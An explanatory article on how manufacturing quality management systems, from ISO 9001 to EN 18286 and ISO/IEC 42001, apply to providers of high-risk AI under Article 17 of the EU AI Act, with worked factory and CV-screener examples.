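# Quality management systems from manufacturing applied to AI providers

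## What is a quality management system, and how did it pass from factories into EU product law?

A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented policies, responsibilities, procedures and checks by which an organisation tries to make its products meet requirements every time. The idea comes from manufacturing, and its best-known form is ISO 9001, a general standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first issued in 1987. More than one million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview by ANSI, ISO's US member body.

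Article 17 of the EU's AI Act now makes a QMS a legal duty for every provider of a high-risk AI system. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. High-risk systems belong to categories, such as recruitment software, that the Act subjects to its strictest product requirements. The duty rests on the idea, much older than AI software, that a company which controls how it works will make acceptable products.

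### Inspecting the product, controlling the process, managing the organisation

*ISO-9000* (Stoddard, 1998), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides the history of industrial quality into three phases. Manufacturers first put inspectors at the end of the production line to keep or reject each finished item. They then moved the checks into production. In the third phase, they made every department responsible for quality, including those that never touch the product.

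Suppose a factory turns steel shafts on a lathe (the numbers here are illustrative). The specified diameter is 10.00 mm, and a shaft passes if it measures between 9.98 and 10.02 mm. The diameters vary with a standard deviation of 0.005 mm. An inspector at the end of the line would accept nearly all the shafts and would notice a problem only once shafts began to fall outside those limits.

The operator therefore measures five shafts every hour and plots their average. These averages vary less than single shafts, with a standard deviation of 0.005 mm divided by the square root of five, or about 0.0022 mm. Three times that is roughly 0.007 mm, so an undisturbed lathe should almost never give an hourly average outside 9.993 to 10.007 mm. One morning the averages are 10.001, 10.004 and 10.009 mm. All five shafts in the last sample would still pass inspection, but their average is over the limit,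 so the operator stops the lathe. If it had kept running until the average reached 10.015 mm, about one shaft in six would have been too thick.

An inspector now measures all 120 shafts made since the previous sample and finds one of 10.021 mm. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. Grinding the shaft down makes it usable but does not prevent the next failure. A corrective action has to remove the cause. The company finds that the lathe's cutting tip had worn out after 1,300 shafts, although the maintenance plan allowed it 2,000. The cause was that three weeks earlier the purchasing department had switched to a cheaper, harder steel, which wears tips faster, and nobody had told the workshop. A new tip alone would have fixed the problem for only a day or so.

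The company cuts the life of a tip to 1,000 shafts and forbids purchasing to change a material without an engineer's signature. Three months later, an internal auditor from outside both departments checks whether people follow the new rules. The workshop follows its rule, but in purchasing two of nine material changes lack a signature. The auditor's report goes to the management review, a periodic meeting where the heads of the company examine the evidence about their system. They decide that the ordering software should block any unsigned change.

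Quality managers call this loop plan-do-check-act. The company plans what it wants and how to get it, carries out the plan, checks the results against it, and acts on the difference. In the factory, the loop repeats every hour at the lathe and every few months in the organisation around it. A QMS is mainly concerned with the slower loop, because the hourly check could find the drift but could not change anything in the purchasing office.

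Process control matters most when the output is hard to inspect. ISO's vocabulary uses the term "special process" for work whose output cannot be readily or economically validated afterwards. Welding is the usual example, because the most reliable test of a weld destroys it.

### What ISO 9001 requires

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 9001 contain its requirements. The outline below follows the final draft of the current edition, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026). In its *ISO 9001 revision update*, the certification company LRQA described the technical content as settled by that stage.

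| Clause | What the organisation must do | In the shaft factory |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the system covers, whose requirements count, and which processes it needs | List turning, maintenance and purchasing, and how each feeds the others |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management set a quality policy, assign responsibilities and answer for the system's effectiveness | Name the person who may stop the lathe |
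| 6. Planning | Address risks and opportunities, set quality objectives, plan changes to the system | Set a target for scrapped shafts |
| 7. Support | Provide people, equipment, competence, measuring instruments and documents | Train operators, keep the gauges accurate |
| 8. Operation | Determine product requirements; control design, suppliers, production and release; deal with nonconforming output | Agree the tolerance, sample hourly, set aside the thick shaft |
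| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure, audit internally, hold management reviews | Audit the signatures, report to management |
| 10. Improvement | React to nonconformities, remove their causes, improve the system | Shorten tip life, require the signature |

Under ISO 9001, an organisation must find out what its customers and the law require, set criteria for its processes and keep evidence that it follows them. These clauses do not specify a diameter. The tolerance of 0.02 mm came from the drawing, and the factory chose its own sampling rule and limit on tool life. A competitor whose customers accept a tolerance of 0.2 mm could hold the same certificate.

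*Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, says that a certificate does not imply a superior product, certify the product itself or guarantee that every item will conform. Customers can expect consistency. The National Research Council's *Elements of ISO 9000* (1998) explains how the standard is supposed to produce it: when a company writes its processes down, it discovers improvised ones that people apply differently from day to day, and once it makes those uniform, the output varies less. The argument is plausible, and researchers have since tested it on certified firms, but it implies only that a company will hit its own target more often, even if that target is a poor one.

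### Certificates, and who stands behind them

ISO does not certify anyone. It defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, and accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards. ISO says that accreditation is voluntary and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. The factory gets its certificate from a certification body, which is usually accredited by a national accreditation body. That national body belongs to an international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which took over the International Accreditation Forum's role in 2026.

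Auditors classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit a company examines itself, in a second-party audit a customer examines a supplier, and in a third-party audit an independent organisation examines the company. Certification audits are third-party audits. According to the German certifier TÜV NORD, the lead auditor reports at the end of the procedure, and the certification body then reviews whether the information is sufficient and whether it can accept the client's corrective actions for any nonconformities. A company can therefore hold a certificate even if an auditor has found a nonconformity, provided the company deals with it.

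The certificate runs for three years. The certifier carries out surveillance audits at least once per calendar year during that time, and a recertification audit starts the next cycle. Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates to make sure clients paid for the next visit. European Accreditation (2026) ruled this out because the certificate has to show the full three-year cycle.

### From military contracts to the 2026 edition

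The standard's ancestor is MIL-Q-9858, a US military specification of April 1959, which a standards catalogue lists as NPFC's *Quality Program Requirements* (1959). The six-page specification required each contractor to establish a quality control system that a government representative could monitor. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the military was struggling with a mass of individual product specifications, and evaluating a contractor's procedures let it inspect the goods in less detail. Saving the buyer inspection work was part of the idea from the start, and it is also part of the appeal for regulators.

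*More Questions and Answers on the ISO 9000 Standard Series* (Breitenberg, 1993), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes what happened next. NATO essentially adopted the American provisions in 1968, and the British Ministry of Defence followed in 1970. In 1979 the British Standards Institution produced BS 5750, the first commercial standard for quality management systems. ISO formed a committee the same year because customers were becoming more demanding and differing national requirements were causing confusion in international trade. The committee's work became the ISO 9000 series of 1987, which incorporated most of BS 5750.

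That first series offered companies three models. ISO 9001 covered design, production, installation and servicing; ISO 9002 left out design; and ISO 9003 covered only final inspection and testing. ISO 9001 listed twenty elements, including contract review, document control and training, which a company could work through separately. The 2000 edition replaced the list with the process approach, under which a company describes its work as linked activities, each turning inputs into outputs that the next one uses. The shaft factory's trouble arose at one of these links.

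The 2015 edition introduced risk-based thinking. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect may be good or bad. In this sense, a risk is anything that could push the organisation away from its intended results, such as a late delivery or an injury. Product-safety law uses the word more narrowly, for harm to people.

ISO published the current edition on 16 September 2026. DNV, another certification company, considers the changes moderate and smaller than those of 2015. Top management must now promote "quality culture and ethical behaviour". The standard now treats risks and opportunities separately and has firmer rules for planning changes to the system. A much longer annex explains the requirements without adding any. ANSI notes that many stakeholders had expected more substantive advances than the clarifications they got. Global ACI (2026) has set a three-year transition.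 From 31 March 2028, certifiers may issue new accredited certificates only for the 2026 edition, and certificates for the 2015 edition expire after 30 September 2029.

### How European product law took the system in

Up to this point, a quality system was something a buyer asked of a seller. A change in how European legislators wrote product law gave it a second use. Under what Breitenberg calls the "old approach", a directive laid down every technical characteristic of a product. Under the "new approach", a directive sets only essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve to protect health, safety and the environment. It leaves the technical detail to the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

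A harmonised standard is one that one of these organisations writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet it benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means they are treated as meeting the legal requirements it covers unless an authority shows otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary. A lift manufacturer may secure its doors in some other way, but it then has to demonstrate that the result satisfies the law instead of relying on the presumption.

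Before selling a product, the maker must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. The European Community, now the EU, drew up eight building blocks for this procedure, called modules, and each directive specified which ones a maker could use. Some modules let the maker declare conformity alone, while others involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. A body designated to approve quality systems under one directive may not be allowed to do so under another.

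Breitenberg's example is the directive on telecommunications terminal equipment, which gave manufacturers three options:

- A notified body examines a specimen of the product, the manufacturer declares that later units match it, and the notified body checks products at random intervals.
- A notified body examines a specimen and also approves the manufacturer's production system under ISO 9002.
- A notified body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system under ISO 9001, design included, and nobody has to examine a specimen.

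The third option is full quality assurance. It shifts most of the burden of proof from the product to the organisation, but still includes an assessment of the product's design against the essential requirements. This fills a gap in ISO 9001, a voluntary scheme that lets the customer and the company set the target. Under full quality assurance, the legislator sets the target, and the notified body must assess whether the system can meet it.

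In 1993, an approved quality system was one of several ways to prove compliance for most regulated products. Even where a manufacturer could simply declare conformity, as with much machinery, the law called for a file on the internal measures that would keep production in line with the directive. Breitenberg found that demand for ISO 9000 certificates came mainly from buyers, who required them in contracts, and much less from regulators.

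### Medical devices and the change of aim

ISO 9001 was written for commerce, which became a problem for regulators who relied on it when the 2000 edition appeared. The US regulator of medical devices, the FDA, had aligned its quality rules with ISO 13485:1996, a standard that added requirements for device makers to the 1994 edition of ISO 9001. The FDA and its counterparts abroad saw three problems with enforcing the 2000 edition. First, it covered customer satisfaction, which goes beyond whether a device is safe and effective and so lies largely outside a device regulator's remit. Second, it covered improvements meant to increase efficiency, which also lie largely outside that remit, unlike the correction of violations. Third, it required less of the documentation that inspectors need to compare what a company intended with what it did. The FDA also could not publish ISO 9001 as a federal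 regulation because the standard is under copyright.

The committee in charge of ISO 13485 responded to these objections in its 2003 edition, which kept the process approach but dropped the aim of enhancing customer satisfaction. It also replaced ISO 9001's requirement to improve the quality system continually with a requirement to keep it effective. Audits, corrective actions and management reviews stayed much the same, but their purpose became compliance with the law. Article 17 of the AI Act and its supporting European standard, EN 18286, give an AI provider's quality system the same purpose.

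## What must an AI provider do under Article 17, and who checks it?

Article 17 requires a provider to have a QMS "that ensures compliance with this Regulation" and to document it in written policies, procedures and instructions. Paragraph 1 lists thirteen aspects, (a) to (m), that the system must include at a minimum. The European Commission's *Article 17* gives the text with all amendments up to 27 July 2026.

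### The thirteen aspects

Points (a) and (e) are about planning. Under point (a), the provider must have a strategy for regulatory compliance that covers conformity assessment and the handling of later modifications. Under point (e), it must list the technical specifications and standards it will apply. Where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, or the provider does not follow them in full, it must explain how else the system will comply.

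Points (b), (c), (d) and (f) cover how the system is made. They require procedures for design, development and quality control, and for tests before, during and after development, with the provider setting how often tests are run. The list is most detailed on data, which are roughly the raw material of a trained system. The provider needs procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing, filtering, aggregating and retaining data, and for anything else it does with data before the system goes on the market. ISO 9001 has nothing so specific, because it has to suit any product.

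Points (g), (h) and (i) include duties defined in other articles. Article 9 requires a risk management system, Article 72 requires post-market monitoring (the planned collection and review of evidence about a system after it is on the market), and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents.

The last four points deal with the organisation. Point (j) requires the provider to organise its communication with authorities, notified bodies, customers and other interested parties. Points (k) and (l) cover record-keeping and resources, including measures to secure supplies. Point (m) requires an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for under every other point. In the shaft factory, such a framework would have specified who had to tell the workshop about the new steel.

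Customer satisfaction, internal audits and management reviews, all familiar from ISO 9001, do not appear among the thirteen.

The duty applies to systems with a high-risk use. Article 17 and EN 18286 don't cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, on their own, and the Act regulates them in a separate chapter. A company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model is the provider of that software and needs the QMS. Under the amended Article 25, it must also agree in writing with the model's supplier on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which reproduces the July 2026 amendments).

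### Small firms, banks and makers of regulated products

A provider may scale its QMS to its size. Since July 2026, Article 17(2) has applied this in particular to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), start-ups and small mid-caps (companies that have outgrown the SME category). It still requires every provider to keep the rigour and level of protection needed for its systems to comply with the Act. For example, a firm of eight people may give one employee three of the roles in the accountability framework, but it may not release a system that fails the Act's accuracy requirement.

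Under Article 63, SMEs, but not small mid-caps, may also comply with certain elements of the QMS in a simplified way, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements. Before July 2026, only microenterprises had this option, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Many providers already run a quality system under another EU law. A maker of medical devices, for example, may add the thirteen aspects to its existing system instead of building a second one. The Commission has to publish guidelines on such combinations by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where it can limit the AI Act's duties, including those of Article 17, because product laws protect people at least as well. A bank that follows the EU's internal governance rules for financial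 institutions counts as having met the QMS duty, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, which it must set up as Article 17 requires.

The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The July 2026 amendments postponed the duty to these dates. According to the recitals, late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

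A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the new rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Few software companies are likely to leave a product unchanged long enough to benefit much from this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendments also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 17 does not apply directly, so AI that performs a safety function in a factory lathe, for example, now comes under machinery law instead.

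### From the list to working procedures

Article 17 lists the procedures a provider must have but gives little detail about their content. EN 18286 supplies that detail. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC wrote it at the Commission's request, because ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, serves an organisation's own objectives more than the Act's. The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*, 2025), and the two bodies adopted the final text on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

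The final standard has to be bought, but the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is public in full. Its wording and numbering differ from the final version. The draft defines quality as a set of characteristics "that fulfils regulatory requirements", and a note adds that quality in ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a CV screener's quality depends on whether it meets legal requirements, such as keeping logs, and not on whether recruiters like it.

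ISO 9001 also requires a company to keep improving its system. The draft likewise requires a provider to "establish, maintain and continually improve" its QMS. The draft's scope also mentioned improvement, but the final standard's scope, as quoted in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), mentions only definition, implementation and maintenance.

The draft distinguishes ISO 9001's kind of risk, such as a provider losing its only data engineer, from risks to people, which require a separate process. It treats risk to people as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, including interference with fundamental rights.

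Under the draft, the provider first determines the system's intended purpose and every legal requirement that applies. It translates these into requirements for the system, which must be complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with one another. "Transparency", for instance, might become a rule that the screen shows a recruiter the three factors that most affected a score. The provider then checks whether the system meets its specifications (verification) and whether those specifications suit the intended purpose (validation). For both, its test plans must state the "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable" measures by which it will accept or reject a result.

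Once the system is in use, the provider monitors it for breaches, using criteria it defined beforehand. A breach can be a single event, a number of events within a period or a gradual shift in performance. After a breach, the provider must take corrective action, as in the shaft factory, and check whether its other AI systems have the same fault. The provider reviews the whole QMS at planned intervals, and again if an investigation of a serious incident finds the QMS inadequate. These controls also cover data, models and services the provider buys, and it remains responsible for work it outsources.

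In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft does not require internal audits, but it lists audit results among the things a review "should" include. It also uses "should" for consulting the people a system affects, even though one of its examples calls it "essential" to consult workers about recruitment software.

### A CV screener that breaches its limit

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications into a shortlist and a reject pile. In its risk assessment, the company identified a risk that the software would reject suitable women more often than suitable men. Before testing, it therefore limits the difference between the two rejection rates to, say, 3 percentage points. Neither the Act nor the draft standard gives a figure, so the company has to choose and justify its own.

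Experienced recruiters assemble a test set of 2,000 women and 2,000 men whom they judge suitable for the jobs. The software rejects 150 of the women (7.5%) and 130 of the men (6.5%), a gap of 1 percentage point. The standard error of that gap is about 0.8 points, so the test would rarely show a gap this small if the true gap were 3 points. The company records the test, completes its conformity assessment and releases the software.

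Under the monitoring plan, recruiters at the customers' offices read a random sample of applications every month without seeing how the software sorted them. In the fifth month, they find 900 suitable women and 900 suitable men. The software rejected 117 of those women (13%) and 63 of the men (7%). The gap is now 6 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is too far above the limit to attribute to chance, so the company opens a nonconformity.

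Its engineers trace the problem to a supplier's component that reads dates from CVs. The supplier had updated it ten weeks earlier, and since then it had recorded parental leave as unemployment, which lowers an applicant's score. The women were more likely than the men to have taken long leave. The company's procedure required a new test whenever its own engineers changed the model, but not when a supplier changed a component.

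When the company goes back to the old component and repeats the original test, the gap falls to 1.1 points. To remove the cause, the company requires the supplier to announce updates and blocks any new version of a component until it passes the full test. It also finds the faulty component in a second product, which matches employees to internal vacancies. If 30,000 suitable women applied in those ten weeks, the software rejected about 1,650 more of them than it would have at the rate in the original test. The company also has to deal with the people already affected, so it gives its customers the list of rejected applications for recruiters to read again.

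A breach of the company's own limit is a serious incident only if it meets the legal definition, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The last of these would apply here if the rejections amounted to unlawful sex discrimination. A system can also discriminate unlawfully while staying within the company's limit.

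If the incident is serious, the provider must report it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in each member state where it occurred. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly one that harms people in several member states. The October 2025 draft applied the two-day limit only to critical infrastructure, so a company with customers across Europe that copied its procedure from the draft could have missed the deadline for a widespread infringement.

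Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider should therefore save a copy of the faulty version and notify the authorities before its engineers experiment with the live system.

### Who carries out the assessment

Nobody outside the company had to approve this software before its release. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, a procedure called internal control. The table combines the rules for listed uses in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the July 2026 amendments for regulated products.

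| Type of system | Who assesses it before it goes on the market |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, for the essential requirements | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
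| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body; if only part of a standard carries a restriction, for that part |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as machinery | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, with no direct role for Article 17 |

Under internal control, the provider itself verifies that its QMS complies with Article 17, as Securiti's *Article 43* explains, and that its technical documentation shows a compliant system. Auditors call this a first-party audit. Where a notified body is involved, it assesses both the QMS and the technical documentation, much as in the full quality assurance of the 1990s. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

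The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

For products under Section A, the original Article 43 made the essential requirements for AI part of the product's assessment but did not mention the QMS. The July 2026 amendments explicitly include an assessment of the Article 17 system. The recitals describe this change as a technical correction. A manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. But if the product's law waives outside assessment for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, a manufacturer can use the waiver only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's essential requirements.

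A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Going back to the old date reader would not normally count, because the company had already assessed that version. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use also don't count, as long as the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

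Outsiders therefore check the CV screener mainly after it is sold. Market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documentation, and fines for breaching most duties under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the recruitment system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead and can enter premises and copy records.

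### What the Official Journal citation gives

The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers who follow the standard can now claim a presumption of conformity, but only with the provisions it covers. The October 2025 draft of the standard listed these as Article 17(1), Article 72 on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to keep that documentation up to date.

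Following EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity for the system's accuracy, human oversight or training data. It also doesn't allow a biometrics provider to choose internal control, because that choice requires standards covering all the essential requirements. Even within Article 17, the presumption in the draft covered risk management only if the provider had a risk management system that complied with Article 9, which a separate standard covers. The draft also left out the proportionality rule in Article 17(2), so a small firm would have to defend its own judgement of how far it could simplify its quality management system.

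The legal basis is a further difficulty, because on a literal reading a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity for the documentation (Article 11) but not for the QMS (Article 17) or post-market monitoring (Article 72). Article 40(1), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on them. Article 11 is in that section, but Article 17 is in Section 3 and Article 72 is in a different chapter. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

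However, in July 2026 the legislators added a paragraph to Article 40(2) instructing the Commission to request standards that facilitate a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in Sections 2 and 3. They evidently thought a presumption for Section 3 was possible. The Act is imprecise elsewhere too, since it defines conformity assessment by reference to Section 2 alone, although the procedures also cover the QMS, as the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* shows. But the new paragraph concerns future standards for joint compliance with the AI Act and product laws, and Article 40(1) still refers only to Section 2.

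The literal reading seems to fit the wording better, but the Commission's reading seems closer to what the legislators intended. The difference hardly matters for a provider whose procedures plainly satisfy Article 17, because records kept under EN 18286 would be good evidence either way. It would matter if an authority decided that a procedure taken from the standard fell short of the law. The authority would have to prove its case if the presumption were valid; otherwise, the provider would have to show that its QMS complied.

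## How does ISO/IEC 42001 differ, and what does its certificate show?

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, two and a half years before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies an AI management system, an organisation-wide system for governing AI, which a company can have certified much as it would an ISO 9001 quality system. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt the standard, including a developer of diagnostic software and a hospital that buys the software.

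### From risks to controls

ISO/IEC 42001, published as ISO's *Information technology* (2023), has the same clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions as ISO's other management standards. Clauses 4 to 10 therefore cover the same topics as in ISO 9001, from the organization's context to improvement. A company with an ISO 9001 system already has procedures for much of what these clauses require, including internal audits, corrective actions and management reviews.

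Under clause 4, the organisation determines its role for the AI systems it deals with, such as developer, supplier or user. It also decides which of its activities the management system covers. Top management then issues an AI policy, which must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system.

Most of what is specific to AI comes in clause 6, on planning:

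1. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. In the AI risk assessment, it identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, which are goals it has set for itself. It estimates how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for the organisation, for individuals and for societies. It then ranks the risks against its criteria.
3. In the AI system impact assessment, it works out what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. The findings can feed into the risk assessment.
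4. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a test or a device.
5. It compares its controls with a reference list in Annex A, to make sure that it has not missed a necessary one.
6. It writes a statement of applicability, which names the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and left out.
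7. The responsible managers approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with the AI Act and a voluntary US framework. An organisation can leave out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no outside rule requires it. It can also add its own controls. A firm that only uses purchased AI might leave out controls on development. The company with the CV screener would struggle to justify leaving out controls on suppliers, because its supplier changed the date reader without warning. About half of the standard's 51 pages is guidance on applying the controls.

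### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

ISO/IEC 42001 keeps ISO's broad definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty", and its risk assessment covers effects on the organisation's AI objectives. The AI Act focuses instead on the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the CV screener also undervalues older applicants (the numbers are again illustrative). Each year, 40,000 suitable people over 55 apply through it. It rejects 12% of them, compared with 7% of suitable younger applicants. Its customers are content because their shortlists are still full of good candidates, and rejected applicants rarely learn the reason. The company puts the chance of a lawsuit or scandal at 2% a year and the cost at €1.5 million, so its expected loss is €30,000 a year. Retraining the software on better data would cost €400,000.

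The bias is a minor threat to the company's income, and repairing it would take more than 13 years to pay for itself. But the harm to people is serious and almost certain to continue, because each year about 2,000 suitable older applicants lose a chance of a job interview that they would have kept if older applicants lost out at the same rate as younger ones.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to go beyond the first calculation and assess the consequences for individuals and societies, so those 2,000 rejections belong in its records. The company's AI policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, which include discrimination law. A note in the standard also allows an organisation to use the harm-based definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards. A conscientious company could therefore reach the same decision under either standard.

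However, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If those criteria give most weight to revenue and lawsuits, it can record a harm to people, rank the risk low and have a manager accept it. A provider under the AI Act also has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has to judge that risk by the harm to people, whether or not they are likely to sue.

### Why the Commission asked for another standard

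The European Commission says European standardisation relies on international standards where possible. But it asked for a new standard because the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the QMS that the AI Act requires.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a fuller explanation, though its views are not necessarily the Commission's. It says that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and it describes "fundamental differences" between managing risks to those objectives and addressing risks to individuals. It also calls for standards that follow the AI product from conception to use, to complement the international standards' focus on the organisation. It still says some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant and suggests that the new quality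 standard could refer to them.

The criticism about objectives is a little too broad for ISO/IEC 42001, given its impact assessment. The criticism about products is stronger, because an organisation may assess its AI systems in groups and chooses which activities to put under the management system. Article 17, by contrast, does not allow a provider to leave a high-risk system out of its QMS.

The table compares the two standards and relies on the October 2025 draft for some details of EN 18286.

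| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible development, supply and use of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Object | The organisation, or the part of it that it puts in scope | The provider's organisation, with procedures that follow each AI system through its life |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | For AI systems, the probability and severity of harm to people, with a separate process for risks to the QMS |
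| Freedom to choose controls | The organisation chooses, compares its choice with 38 reference controls and gives reasons | The provider must cover all the applicable aspects of Article 17 but chooses its methods and numerical limits |
| Who uses it | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity for the provisions it covers, subject to the doubt about Article 40 |

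*The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (January 2024), from the law firm DLA Piper, predicted that CEN and CENELEC would adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and that it would thereby become a harmonised standard. They did adopt it in 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The British Standards Institution's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) states that the European version does not change the requirements or the guidance.

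However, adoption did not make EN ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard. The letters "EN" mean that a document is a European standard, but not that the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, as it has EN 18286. The catalogue of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), lists "None" under related directives or regulations for EN ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer who sees "EN" on a supplier's certificate could easily mistake it for evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

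### How much of the work carries over

The law firm CMS concludes that most organisations can adapt their existing management systems rather than start again, since the draft of EN 18286 has one annex mapping it to ISO 9001 and another mapping it to ISO/IEC 42001. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, also considers ISO/IEC 42001 a foundation for the Act's quality and risk management systems, but one that leaves some EU requirements uncovered. Pötsch proposed that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security fill the gaps with a national standard based on ISO/IEC 42001.

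If the company with the CV screener had an AI management system, it would probably need to make few changes to its procedures for training staff, controlling documents and correcting faults. It would have to add a strategy for conformity assessment and a procedure for reporting serious incidents within the Act's deadlines. It would also have to check that its risk assessment treats harm to applicants the way the Act does.

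Dhiman warns that tables matching one framework's clauses to another's make the frameworks look interchangeable, although they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in what "risk" means in each. A table row pairing the two risk assessments would hide the problem of the applicants over 55. Dhiman still thinks a company can use one set of controls and one body of evidence for several frameworks, provided it records the verdict under each framework separately. The proposal is conceptual, and Dhiman has not tested it in companies over time.

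ISO/IEC 42001 is useful outside the EU because it does not depend on any country's law, so a developer can show the same certificate to customers in Canada and Japan. The standard can also apply to AI that Article 17 does not cover, such as an ordinary customer-service chatbot or a general-purpose model sold on its own. Legislators can give the standard legal weight too. Colorado's original AI Act recognised it as a basis for an affirmative defence, a defence that the accused company has to prove. But Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as Dhiman notes, so a company that sought certification for this purpose may have lost the benefit.

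### What certifiers must do

In July 2025, ISO published its first standard specifically for the bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems.

Many of the additions concern auditors' competence. An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. During a transition period until 2027, they can count audits of information security systems as some of the required experience with AI management systems.

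One year of work with AI is little experience for judging a complex model, so the standard also sets requirements for the team. Together, its members must know every control in Annex A and understand the technology and business in scope, such as image recognition in healthcare. They must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. For the CV screener, that would mean tracing wrongly rejected applications to the missing rule on suppliers' updates.

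Other rules protect the certifier's independence. It may not outsource the certification work, advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. During an audit, it may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions.

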